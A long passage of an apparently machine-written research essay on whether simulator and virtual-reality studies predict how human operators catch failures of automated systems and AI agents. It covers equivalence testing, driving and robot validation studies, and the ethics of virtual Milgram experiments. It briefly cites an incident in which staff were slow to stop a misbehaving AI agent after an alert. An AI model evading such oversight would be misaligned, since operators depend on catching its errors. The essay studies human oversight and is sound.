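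The crews rated themselves more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. The crews may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, or they may have sensed a danger that a few scenarios did not reveal.

The small sample is a more serious problem. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has a four-in-five chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences between conditions. Smaller effects could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). When they added data from two further scenarios, the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p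 = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, but power depends on the size of the effect to be detected, and a meta-analysis based on ranks does not provide that size.

The crews also faced a stuck valve four times. Some found the remedy early and others late or not at all, so they had not all learned the answer. Even so, the fourth stuck valve would not surprise a crew as the first did. Keeping only each crew's first scenario would leave about two crews in each condition, too few to compare.

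Wickens and colleagues also note that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown whether the trade-off existed. They are right that it was not a clean test. They concede that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, which was Jamieson and Skraaning's original complaint. Accident reports show that skilled crews can lose track of what automated systems are doing, but not whether less automation would have served them better.

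Neither side has isolated the effect of expertise. The nuclear study differed from most of the laboratory studies in its participants, task, teams, simulator and kind of failure. A direct test, which could be run in Rancor, would give students and licensed operators the same aid, at a low and a high degree of automation, and have the aid itself make one mistake. Until someone runs that test, a designer has reason to worry that more automation will make failures worse for professionals, but has no good estimate of how much worse.

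### Jobs that nobody has held for long

Researchers know whom they would ideally recruit for a study of nuclear plant operators, but when a job is new, they first have to decide who counts as a real operator.

Sometimes the operators of interest are ordinary people. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied drivers of a simulated car that drove itself but required them to take over when necessary. The car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely with no fault alert, and in half of the runs a warning appeared when the gap became dangerous. Of 72 volunteers, 50 produced usable data. They were aged 19 to 39 and had held a licence for nearly eight years on average. Their trust in automated driving fell after these failures, and they trusted the car more during runs with a warning.

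People like these volunteers will buy such cars, so the volunteers were not standing in for anyone else, although a sample with nobody over 39 leaves out many buyers. Correa-Jullian and colleagues distinguish everyday users from trained safety drivers, and expect everyday users to have more trouble matching their trust to what the system can do. The results should not be applied to someone employed to supervise a fleet of robotaxis from a remote centre, who may have to work out which of several cars needs help without feeling the car move or hearing the traffic.

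A study of fleet supervision could recruit both former safety drivers and experienced dispatchers. Safety drivers know how automated cars fail, but they have practised watching one car from inside it. Dispatchers have practised dividing their attention but know little about the cars. The study could compare how soon each group notices failures, and the result would also help a company decide whom to hire.

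Experience with software agents goes out of date quickly because the common failures change, so years of experience are a poor way to choose participants. It would be better to record how many hours each person has spent with the current version and whether they have seen it fail.

Knowledge of the work stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular AI model. An accountant who supervises an agent can recognise an absurd tax figure whichever model produced it. For an experiment on an accounting agent, accountants who have never used one may therefore be better participants than enthusiasts who have used many agents but cannot read a balance sheet.

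### Training a volunteer and testing the result

Volunteers should train until they reach a standard set by professionals on the same task, rather than for a fixed number of hours. An hour of training is enough to operate Rancor competently but would not make someone a good supervisor, and the engineering students still made more errors than professionals after three hours. By the end of training, volunteers should follow the normal procedures with about as few errors as professionals and be able to predict what the gauges will do after a given fault.

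Volunteers also need to learn what the AI is like, but if their training includes the failure that the experiment will stage, they will be ready for it. The trainer can let them practise on equipment faults without the AI, then give them a long period in which the AI works well apart from one or two mistakes of a different kind. Even those mistakes will make people more careful, as Manzey and colleagues' students were after an early error. The volunteers' experience should therefore match that of the operators they represent, so if real operators have never seen the AI fail, the volunteers should not see it fail in training.

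To train as a team, the same people need to work together in agreed roles before the test. Two strangers at adjacent screens can rely on each other, but neither has learned when the other tends to miss things. To test the effect of accountability, an experimenter could tell half of the participants that they will have to justify their decisions to an experienced operator afterwards. This recreates the awkwardness of being questioned, but not the risk of losing a licence. If it changes how often people check the AI's output, researchers should be cautious about results from volunteers who aren't held accountable. Much of this would be difficult to arrange with people who join online for 20 minutes, so online experiments are better suited to studying first impressions of a simple system.

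To show that trained volunteers are adequate substitutes, researchers have to compare them with professionals in an equivalence test, like the one Shipman and colleagues used for anxiety scores. If the two groups really are the same, the number needed in each for an 80 per cent chance of showing it is roughly

n = 17 × (s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the measure and m is the largest difference the researcher would accept. Suppose that people's checking shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a difference of 10 would be tolerable. The study then needs about 70 professionals and 70 volunteers. It could also manage with 40 professionals if it tested about 240 volunteers, which is a sensible exchange when professionals are scarce.

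Yes-or-no outcomes need much larger samples. If 20 per cent of each group misses the AI's first error, showing that the groups differ by less than 10 percentage points requires over 270 people in each. Few researchers will be able to recruit that many licensed reactor operators, so they will usually have to establish equivalence on checking or response time and treat the professionals' rate of missed errors as a rough estimate.

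Equal averages are also not quite the right target. An experimenter who wants to know what a deadline does needs it to have the same effect on both groups, even if volunteers check less throughout. The quantity to test is

D = (V_deadline − V_calm) − (P_deadline − P_calm)

where V and P are the average checking shares of volunteers and professionals. If a deadline lowers checking from 60 to 40 per cent among volunteers and from 80 to 60 among professionals, D is zero. Volunteers would then be adequate for measuring the effect of the deadline, but not for predicting how often a real operator checks. With different people in the calm and deadline conditions, each of the four groups has to be twice as large as in the simpler comparison, or about 140 people in the first example. Testing everyone in both conditions would reduce the number, at the risk that habits formed under the deadline carry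 over.

A cheaper first step is to give volunteers different amounts of training, such as one, three and ten hours, and see whether the effect of the deadline changes. If it is still changing at ten hours, there is no reason to think the volunteers behave like professionals yet. If it has stopped changing but still differs from the effect in a small group of professionals, more of the same training is unlikely to help, and the volunteers may instead lack a professional's team or accountability.

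When a job is too new to have experienced operators, researchers can compare the first hires' results as they gain experience. They could test them in the simulator in their first week and again after one month and three months, each time with a different failure and the deadlines they face at work. A new group of volunteers would take the same test on each date, to show whether a change in the results comes from the operators' experience or from a new version of the AI.

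## How virtual results are checked against real operations

Even well-chosen operators may behave differently in a virtual control room than they do at work. To check this, researchers have to run the same task in both places, so they can only compare responses to failures mild enough to stage in real operations.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether a virtual warehouse can predict how quickly its staff stop an AI-controlled sorting machine. For the test, the machine will start sending parcels to the wrong bay, which is annoying but harmless. A sound validation study would go like this:

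1. Build the virtual warehouse from the real one, with the same display, stop button, instructions, pay and script for the failure.
2. Assign staff at random to the real or the virtual version, and test both groups over the same weeks.
3. Record the same things in both, such as which parcels people check, whether they stop the machine, and how long after the first wrong parcel they do so.
4. Before collecting any data, state the largest difference between the two versions that would be acceptable.
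5. Test whether the data rule out a larger difference.

The acceptable difference, or margin, depends on what the company will do with the result. An error of one second hardly matters if staff have a minute before a wrong parcel leaves on a lorry, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency like the one in Tempe.

The last step is an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out the virtual result being higher than the real one by more than the margin, m, and the other whether they rule out its being lower by more than m. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both succeed. In practice, the researcher calculates the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −m and +m.

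A different margin can change the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis that includes studies of AI advice to jurors, reports an effect of 0.015 standard deviations. The data were sufficient to show that this effect was negligible with a margin of 0.15, but not with one of 0.10. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore nearly always choose one wide enough to call the effect negligible.

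These steps test absolute validity. To test relative validity, the company would need at least two conditions in both the real and virtual warehouses, such as with and without an alarm, and would compare the alarm's effect in each. The task must also be one that people respond to in different ways, because if almost everyone does the same thing in reality, matching that behaviour in the virtual version is only weak evidence of validity. Almost everyone may have behaved the same way in the robot evacuation that researchers repeated in a headset.

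### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

Many validation studies test for a statistically significant difference instead of setting a margin for how much difference is acceptable. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on driving simulators, defines absolute validity as the absence of statistical differences between simulated and real driving. Under that definition, a simulator is more likely to pass when a study has few participants, because small samples often miss real differences.

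In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had 30 people tour a small art gallery with a robot guide, ten in a real room, ten in a headset and ten on a screen with a gamepad. On a trust questionnaire scored out of 100, the averages were 83.9 in the real gallery, 78.8 in the headset and 81.7 on the screen. These differences were not significant.

The published figures are enough to work out what this means. The real gallery and the headset differ by 5.1 points, with standard deviations of 12.50 and 8.45, so the standard error of the difference is

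√(12.50² / 10 + 8.45² / 10) ≈ 4.8

An ordinary significance test of the difference between the virtual and real settings gives a p-value of about 0.30, so the data don't show that the settings differ. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 13 points. If five points is the most a researcher would accept, the data can't rule out a gap more than twice as large. If the settings really do agree, a study would need about 77 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing agreement to within five points.

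Plomin and colleagues tried to reduce the chance of missing a difference between the real gallery and the headset by setting the significance threshold at p < 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05. With ten people in each group, a simple test would still miss a true gap of five points about six times in ten.

The distance people kept from the robot is more informative. On the way to the first painting, they stayed 0.74 metres away in the real gallery and 0.98 metres away in the headset, which counts as a difference at the researchers' threshold (p = 0.057). By the fifth painting, the averages were one centimetre apart, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference from −24 to 22 centimetres. If the researchers had set an equivalence margin of 25 centimetres beforehand, they could have claimed equivalence at the fifth painting.

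Plomin and colleagues meant the distance people kept from the robot to indicate trust. People using the screen started almost two metres away. Some had never held a gamepad, and two said they had stepped back to fit both the robot and the painting into view. At first, then, distance partly reflected the controls and the screen's field of view.

They acknowledge that their sample was small and attribute this mainly to the pandemic. *Virtual reality check*, an announcement by Plomin's institute, Fraunhofer FOKUS, omits this caveat and concludes from the lack of significant effects that researchers can use headsets and screens to study service robots cheaply. This mistake is common. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76 to 85 per cent of those discussing a non-significant result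 treated it as showing no effect.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a large study can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. If a virtual warehouse slowed everyone by a twentieth of a second, a test for differences with thousands of participants would detect the delay, but a sensible equivalence test would still count the virtual and real warehouses as equivalent.

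### Robots that malfunction

The comparison of virtual and real results that comes closest to an AI failure involves a heavy industrial robot. *Emotional Experience in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2023) tested 40 people wearing headsets in a detailed virtual copy of a factory cell, where they attached eight small parts to a car's front axle carrier that the robot brought them. An earlier experiment had tested 25 other people with the real robot. In both, participants reported their feelings every ten seconds and filled in questionnaires on anxiety, trust and willingness to use the robot.

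The researchers compared the two groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here, a value of 2 means the data are twice as probable if the settings agree as if they differ, and values below 1 favour a difference. By convention, a value between one third and 3 is weak evidence.

| | No malfunction | After a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.07 | 0.62 |
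| Trust | 2.09 | 0.82 |
| Willingness to use the robot | 1.73 | 1.47 |

The paper concludes that results from the headset carry over to real operations when the robot works normally, but that anxiety and trust differ between the two settings after a malfunction. All six values are weak evidence for these conclusions. A reader who began by thinking a difference and no difference equally likely would end up about 67 per cent confident that anxiety was the same in both settings without a malfunction, and 62 per cent confident that it differed after one.

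After the malfunction, which was the sound of a compressed-air cylinder breaking, people in the headset were more anxious and trusted the robot less than people in the real cell. If the difference is real, it goes against the usual worry that virtual danger is too mild. However, the two failures were not properly matched. The sound came as the participant attached the first part in the headset, but when the robot arrived in the real cell, where participants could also see the experimenter. The timing alone might explain the stronger reaction.

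People's arousal rose when the real robot first approached them but did not visibly rise with the virtual one. Half of the headset group also experienced a different malfunction, in which the robot ran into them unless they moved out of its way. Repeating this with the real robot would have been unsafe, so there were no real-world results to compare for the failure where simulation was most needed.

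In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard tested whether people understood what a guide robot was telling them to do. Some participants watched a virtual robot on video, some watched a real robot on video, and 48 saw a real robot in person. Understanding differed significantly between these conditions for only one of the robot designs. The result is useful for choosing signs and gestures, but participants only had to say what the robot meant, and people might understand a virtual robot as well as a real one yet obey only one of them.

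Studies that compare a headset with a screen but include no physical robot can't show which is closer to reality. Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality*, had 119 people check parcels with an unreliable scanner and a robotic crane that sounded an alarm when it classified the contents as wrong. The reward for a correct decision shrank over ten seconds. People adjusted to the crane's reliability, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, in much the same way on a screen and in a headset.

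Rodriguez and colleagues also report that people in the headset increasingly left the decision to the crane. They call this effect significant in their conclusion, but their results give p = 0.07. They also inferred that a person was deferring whenever that person scanned and completed an order in under two seconds, but that speed depends partly on whether the person is using a mouse or picking up virtual objects.

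### Driving simulators and real roads

Researchers have compared simulators with reality far more often for driving than for supervising AI. A systematic review of driving simulator validation studies found 44 direct comparisons with on-road driving. About half of the simulators achieved absolute or relative validity, and a third produced invalid results.

The comparison most relevant to operators is of drivers taking control from an automated car. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 on English motorways in a Tesla using Autopilot. A voice asked the drivers to take back control or hand it to the car, but there was no emergency. The median time to take back control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road.

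Eriksson and colleagues accept that this rules out absolute validity, but claim strong relative validity because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97. They matched drivers by sex, age and experience, but sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them. Two sorted lists both rise, so they correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. For example, if five matched drivers take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds in a simulator and 4, 3, 6, 2 and 5 on the road, the correlation is 0.1. Sorting the road times into 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 raises it to 1.

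The high correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. This matters to designers because the slowest driver in the road test took over 15 seconds. But relative validity means that a change of conditions has the same effect in both settings, and the study's only such comparison is between handing over control and taking it back. Taking control back was 0.36 seconds slower than handing it over in the simulator, but 0.10 seconds faster on the road. These differences are small and may be noise, but they don't support the claim of relative validity.

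Drivers also used a touch screen in the simulator but a stalk or the pedals and wheel in the Tesla, and only the road group had experience with driver assistance. Either difference could account for some of the delay.

Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) studied a situation closer to an emergency in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*. While drivers kept a steady speed on a test track, a metre-wide gym ball rolled across the road in front of them, then again later in the drive. Twenty-eight people did this in a real car and, some weeks later, in a motion simulator. They believed the two sessions were separate studies. Another 13 people used only the simulator.

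Drivers held their speed similarly in the simulator and the real car until a ball appeared. Braking was then 20 per cent more frequent in the simulator, but heart rate and other signs of stress rose clearly only in the real car. In the half minute around the ball's appearance, people in the real car drove about 7 km/h slower than those who had only used the simulator. Drivers therefore seemed more cautious in the simulator when judged by how often they braked, but less cautious when judged by their speed.

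A presence questionnaire would not have revealed the problem either. People who drove both the simulator and the real car gave the simulator higher scores on several of the questionnaire's scales, including the feeling of being in the place.

The next table also includes a cannabis study, *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, because it varied the same condition, oral THC, both in a simulator and on the road.

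| Measure | Real car | Simulator | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take back control on request | 3.08 s | 4.56 s | No condition to compare |
| Braking at the second ball | Harder than at the first | Harder than at the first | Direction |
| Heart rate when the ball appeared | About 5 beats a minute higher | No clear rise | Neither direction nor size |
| Weaving in the lane, from placebo to the higher dose | 19.6 to 22.1 cm | 20.3 to 23.3 cm | Direction, and roughly the size |
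| Delay in responding to the car ahead, from placebo to the lower dose | 2.75 to 3.70 s | 2.29 to 2.41 s | Direction only |

The THC study treats its weaving results as evidence of absolute validity because the difference between road and simulator was not significant. The averages are close, but the study did not define how close they had to be. The last row shows why agreement in the direction of an effect may not be enough. The lower dose slowed drivers' responses by almost a second on the road but by about a tenth of a second in the simulator, so someone relying on the simulator would have badly underestimated the danger. The test for whether the drug's effect differed between the two was not significant (p = 0.40), but the analysis involved only about a dozen people.

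People's choices may again carry over from virtual reality to real settings better than their timing does. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, cites a study in which pedestrians chose similar gaps between cars in virtual reality and on a real street, but waited longer before crossing in virtual reality. Another study it cites found riskier crossing in virtual reality, so this pattern is not reliable.

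Researchers may describe a simulator as validated when the tests it passed have little to do with the behaviour they are studying. In *Lane departure on combined curves*, the validation consisted of checking that at least three quarters of drivers did not feel sick, stopped within two metres of a line and found the size of traffic signs realistic. These are sensible checks of the equipment, but they would not show whether a distracted driver notices that the automation has failed.

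### When the real job is done at a screen

Driving simulators have to imitate the view of the road and the movement of the car, but an operator who supervises an AI agent or a remote vehicle already works at a screen. An experimenter can therefore copy the whole interface on an ordinary monitor. Using a headset instead would replace the real display with an imitation.

Gregor (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, had 39 people monitor an autonomous container ship as it crossed icy Arctic waters. Each person used a desktop screen, a larger display that filled more of their view, and a headset, spending about eight minutes on each. Prompts appeared from time to time, and after accepting one, participants answered questions about the ship and how much they trusted the system.

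The headset did little to improve people's understanding of the situation. The larger display had the best average accuracy scores, but the overall differences were not significant. The headset's drawbacks were clearer, as people took longer to accept the prompts and had the most motion sickness. In the headset, people answered more slowly if they felt sicker and faster if they played video games more often. A researcher who used headset response times to judge supervisors would therefore partly be measuring motion sickness and video game habits.

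Some of the delay came from the design, which kept the console in one place in the virtual world and had participants point at it with a hand-held controller instead of a mouse. Gregor also expects motion sickness to become more of a problem in the longer sessions that research on complacency needs. Trust tended to be highest at the desktop, but only some comparisons were statistically significant. A few of the significant results could be due to chance, because Gregor analysed several overlapping groups of participants.

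Gregor used virtual reality to try out displays for future control centres and had no real control centre to compare them with. A desktop simulation is the better default for replicating an existing job because it keeps the operator's real screen, mouse and habits. A headset is worth using when the failure involves something in the room, such as a robot within arm's reach, smoke, or colleagues whose reactions the operator can see. If it is unclear whether the room matters, the researcher can run the same failure at a real desk and at a virtual copy of it, then test whether operators override the AI at equivalent rates.

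### The missing benchmark

All of these comparisons rely on events that researchers could stage for real. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a simulator study, notes that some critical driving scenarios "could never be safely performed in the real world". Researchers also cannot safely or ethically stage a real case of an AI about to cause serious harm to measure how often operators would override it, so they have to look for partial substitutes.

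| Substitute | What it can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a failure happens in practice, and in what order people respond | Failures that operators caught without harm |
| Remote-assistance logs | How quickly operators respond when a vehicle asks for help | Errors the vehicle did not notice itself |
| Logs of AI agents | When users checked, stopped or reversed an action | Whether the action was wrong, unless someone reviews it |
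| Unannounced drills | How often real operators catch a harmless error on an ordinary day | Behaviour when the harm is real |
| Full-scope simulators | How trained crews use the real controls and procedures | Whether they would be as alert at work |

Incident reports can show that a sequence of events is possible. At OpenAI, staff acknowledged an alert about an agent long before they ended its run. An experiment that ended when the participant noticed the failure would miss most of that delay. But incident reports can't be used to calculate an override rate. If operators stopped 950 of 1,000 failures in time and the other 50 caused accidents, a database of accidents would contain only the 50, and operators would seem never to succeed. Similarly, the Reddit accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected do not show how many failures users had a chance to stop.

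Company records can be more systematic. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to failures of its self-driving prototypes, based on 272 events on public roads. In the experiments they reviewed, drivers of highly automated cars took an average of 2.96 seconds after a request to take over. The gap might arise because simulators slow people down, or because Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to watch the car. Such records also provide little information about failures that no one noticed, because those have no response time. The Google figure is over ten years old and comes from prototypes, so it is a poor guide to how people who supervise AI today would respond.

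Logs of AI agents could give a proper rate if someone also looked for the errors that users missed. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 sessions, and in 40 of them a user stopped the agent from doing something seriously wrong. An auditor picks 500 of the other 9,960 at random and finds two with a serious error that nobody stopped. The estimated number of missed errors is

2/500 × 9,960 ≈ 40

so users caught about half. The estimate is very rough, because two errors in 500 sessions are compatible with a true override rate anywhere from about 22 to 89 per cent. If the auditor checked 5,000 sessions and found 20 errors, the range would shrink to about 39 to 62 per cent. That would be precise enough to expose a simulation in which 90 per cent of people stopped the agent, provided that the errors in both were equally hard to spot.

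Real operations produce few errors to study, but unannounced drills can add some. Airport security software already does this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Similarly, a company could have an agent propose deleting dummy records, with a block that prevents any real loss, and see whether the user objects. Users would be at their own desks, with their usual workload and any complacency they had built up, which are all hard to recreate in a laboratory. With 200 users and one drill each, a miss rate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The drills would have to be rare so that users did not start to expect them.

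Full-scope simulators of nuclear plants and aircraft let researchers test professional crews in emergencies that nobody could stage for real. If a cheaper virtual simulator gave similar results, that would show it had lost little by comparison, but not that either simulator matches a real emergency. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers performed similarly in two different simulators, but their simulator results had little relation to the errors they made on the road.

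The most useful check available now would probably combine a drill with a virtual copy of it. Operators would face the same harmless AI error at work and in the simulation, and the researcher would test whether the override rates were equivalent. Agreement on a mild error doesn't guarantee agreement on a severe one. The drivers, for example, matched on speed only until the ball appeared. The researcher could therefore stage several errors of increasing seriousness, all safe to use at work. If the rates at work and in the simulation differ by 2 percentage points for a misfiled document, 6 for a wrong payment that the bank will hold and 12 for a blocked deletion, the simulation becomes less accurate as the stakes rise, and nobody should use it to predict what happens in a disaster.

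## Whether frightening participants in a simulation is acceptable

The best argument for frightening people in a simulation is that the alternatives are worse. A virtual car cannot hit anyone, and a participant who has had enough can take off the headset. Without such experiments, many operators would first face a serious AI failure at work, where other people's safety is at stake. A simulation that is too gentle has drawbacks too. Wagner argues that unrealistic simplifications in evacuation research could eventually increase the risks to evacuees.

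A simulated danger can still distress participants. Making the threat more convincing may improve the data, but it may also make participants suffer more.

### Milgram's experiment with a virtual victim

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person, the Learner, increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the Learner was an accomplice, but participants did not know this, and almost all showed signs of distress. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychologists now regard his methods as unethical.

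Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the Learner with a computer-generated woman to see whether people would treat the situation as real while knowing it was not. Participants wore 3D glasses in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor. Some saw and heard the Learner, who protested more and more and finally slumped forward. The others received her answers as text, without protests.

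| | Saw and heard the Learner | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Stopped early | 6 | 0 |
| Average heart rate, before the task and at its end | 70 and 78 | 78 and 79 |
| Typical wait before the next shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

In interviews afterwards, everyone who had seen the virtual learner said the experience had given them negative feelings. One participant had to keep reminding herself that nobody was being hurt. Still, the rise in heart rate, eight beats a minute, was modest, and Slater and colleagues describe the reactions as weaker than those Milgram saw.

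The figures on stopping weaken the claim that people can simply leave. Half of the participants who wanted to stop carried on, although they would have lost nothing by leaving. Some may have thought of stopping only briefly. But when participants asked what to do, the experimenter sitting beside them said that they could stop whenever they wanted and that continuing was best for the experiment, so some may have stayed out of politeness.

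### The equivalence principle

In *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality*, Ramirez and LaBarge (2018) argue that if it would be wrong to make someone have an experience in reality, it is also wrong to make them have it in a "virtually real" setting. With this equivalence principle, they reject the argument some researchers have made that virtual reality allows experiments that would be unethical anywhere else.

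An experience is virtually real if people react to it much as they would to the real thing. Ramirez and LaBarge think this depends on perspectival fidelity and context-realism. Perspectival fidelity is how closely the scene matches a person's normal point of view, for example by being in first person without background music. Context-realism is how far the virtual world and its inhabitants behave as the user expects. Photographic detail matters much less. The Learner in Slater and colleagues' study looked blocky but reacted plausibly to pain.

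Suppose a researcher recreates the Tempe crash in a headset. It would be wrong to make someone kill a pedestrian, so the principle counts against letting participants experience a convincing collision. The researcher can end the scene just before impact and loses little by doing so, having already recorded whether and when the operator responded.

Applied literally, the principle would also rule out ViRTRAS, which frightens people with a virtual drop, because it would be wrong to send someone along an unprotected ramp 70 metres up. But that would be wrong mainly because people could die, so a fairer comparison is with a real version in which nobody could come to harm, such as a high walkway with a safety harness. Most people would accept that for willing adults. Milgram's experiment fails even this less strict test. His shocks were fake, so nobody could have died from them, yet critics condemned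 him for deceiving and distressing people. Slater and colleagues removed the deception about the victim but only reduced the distress.

Ramirez and LaBarge also give a more flexible version of their principle, in which a simulation needs a stronger justification the more likely it is to feel real. This is more useful to an ethics committee than a ban, because most experiments feel more real than a cartoon but less real than an actual emergency.

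Ramirez and LaBarge argued that it would be impermissible to create a convincing simulation of the footbridge dilemma, in which a participant can push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. In *Hit by the Virtual Trolley*, Rueda (2022) replies that stress is not trauma, and that nobody has shown that such experiments traumatise people. In an experiment on a related dilemma, where participants could divert the trolley to another track, 15 of 365 did not finish because of distress or discomfort, which is a reason for care but does not establish lasting harm.

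A lack of evidence is not very reassuring either. Slater (2021), in *Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality*, describes writing on the subject, including his own, as opinion without data. Small follow-up studies would not settle the question. If n people take part and none suffers lasting harm, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

which is 7.5 per cent for a study of 40 people and 1 per cent for one of 300.

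### Using less fear

Researchers may not need to frighten anyone to compare two alarm displays. Studying how danger affects people's checking of the aid does require some fear, but perhaps less than researchers assume. A pilot study with ViRTRAS could add ramps at 5, 10 and 20 metres, between its two existing heights, and the main experiment could use the lowest ramp that changes how often people check the aid.

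Another option is a small but real stake. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) had volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders, so she needed no cover story. In a similar experiment on AI, two operators could take turns supervising a system, with each mistake costing the other a little money. This would also make participants responsible for each other.

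### Consent to a surprise

The Declaration of Helsinki, which ethics committees treat as fundamental, gives participants a right to as much information about a study as possible. But an operator who knows that the AI will recommend the wrong valve after 40 minutes will be waiting for the error. Researchers can usually resolve this conflict by describing the kind of event in advance and withholding the details.

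| Tell participants beforehand | Tell them afterwards |
|---|---|
| The AI can make mistakes | Which mistakes the researchers staged |
| Some sessions include alarms, accidents or people who appear to be injured | Whether theirs was meant to include one |
| The researchers are holding back some details | What they held back, and why |
| What the equipment records and who will see it | How to withdraw their data |

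Holbrook and colleagues gave a warning of this kind before their simulated shooting. But Wagner and colleagues explain that the calm tour that followed was partly meant to mislead participants into assuming that no emergency would occur. Misleading them in this way goes further than withholding the timing of the emergency.

Researchers can easily deceive participants even when participants know a simulation isn't real. Slater and colleagues describe their experiment as free of deception, and everyone did know that the Learner was virtual. But the researchers told participants they were testing whether discomfort would help her remember the words, when a script fixed her answers. This was a fairly harmless lie. Lying to operators about an AI they use at work is riskier, because they may not believe the researcher who later tells them that the real system is sound.

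An honest warning may still make people more watchful. To counter this, researchers can ask for consent to several sessions at once, most of them uneventful. They can also measure the effect by giving half the participants a general warning and the other half a more detailed one, provided both warnings tell people enough to decide whether to take part.

Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged Milgram's procedure with 14 professional actors instead of unsuspecting volunteers. The actors developed their characters with a director, and the researchers withheld some of the context from the actors. Using actors might help researchers test a script, but an actor playing an operator is probably a poor guide to how quickly real operators notice a fault.

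### Withdrawal and exclusion

*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) reports a later virtual version of Milgram's experiment that made leaving easier. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter asked him to continue. If he was still reluctant, she asked whether he wanted to quit, and ended the session if he said yes. Six of the 40 students quit. Asking participants whether they want to quit spares them the awkwardness of raising the subject themselves, but a study that isn't about obedience has no reason to press them to continue first.

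An experiment on AI failures also needs separate ways to stop the AI and to stop the experiment. With a single stop button, the researcher could not tell whether a participant had successfully overridden the AI or was frightened and wanted to withdraw.

Researchers then have to decide what to do with the data from people who leave. Slater and colleagues excluded a participant who had stopped after five shocks. Including that person would have raised the number of early departures from 6 out of 23 to 7 out of 24. The difference here is small, but excluding the most upset participants makes an experiment look less distressing than it was.

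Participants who leave a frightening simulation early can also distort the main result. Suppose that 50 people supervise an AI in a calm simulation and 35 of them (70 per cent) stop it when it fails. Another 50 face a frightening version, but ten leave before the failure, and 32 of the remaining 40 (80 per cent) stop the AI. The higher rate doesn't show that fear helped, because the rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 64 per cent, if none of the ten who left would have stopped the AI, to 84 per cent, if all of them would have. The researcher should report this range, along with the number of people who left each version.

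Rueda sensibly recommends warning people on the consent form about stress, letting them leave without losing pay, and offering a psychological consultation afterwards, with free treatment for anyone who needs it. Rueda also suggests larger rewards, which are harder to defend because money can persuade people to stay when they want to leave. Paying everyone in full, including those who quit, would largely solve this problem.

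Someone should also be in the room to notice distress. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes a study in which participants used their own headsets at home, with results similar to those from laboratories. Home studies may be adequate for mild scenarios, but a researcher who isn't in the room may not see that a participant is panicking.

### What a debriefing has to repair

Slater and colleagues began their debriefing inside the simulation. After an interview, a curtain opened and the Learner appeared and said, "Nothing happened, I'm fine." The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment and checked participants for ill effects. A same-day check cannot detect distress that appears a week later, so a frightening experiment should also include a follow-up call.

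Participants may also need help with what they have learned about themselves. In one footbridge experiment that the review describes, 10 per cent of people who read about the dilemma said they would push the man, but 70 per cent of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed him. Each group had just 20 people, but the gap suggests that many of those who pushed would not have expected to.

An operator who lets a virtual pedestrian die may feel unfit for the job. The researcher can tell the operator how many others missed the same failure and explain what made it hard to see. If few others missed it, the researcher can still truthfully say that one staged episode is a poor measure of anyone's ability.

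Slater asks whether a second virtual experience could undo harm from the first. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants, chosen at random, another session in which the AI fails more visibly, so that most of them catch the failure. A week later, they could compare the two groups' distress and confidence.

### When the participants are employees

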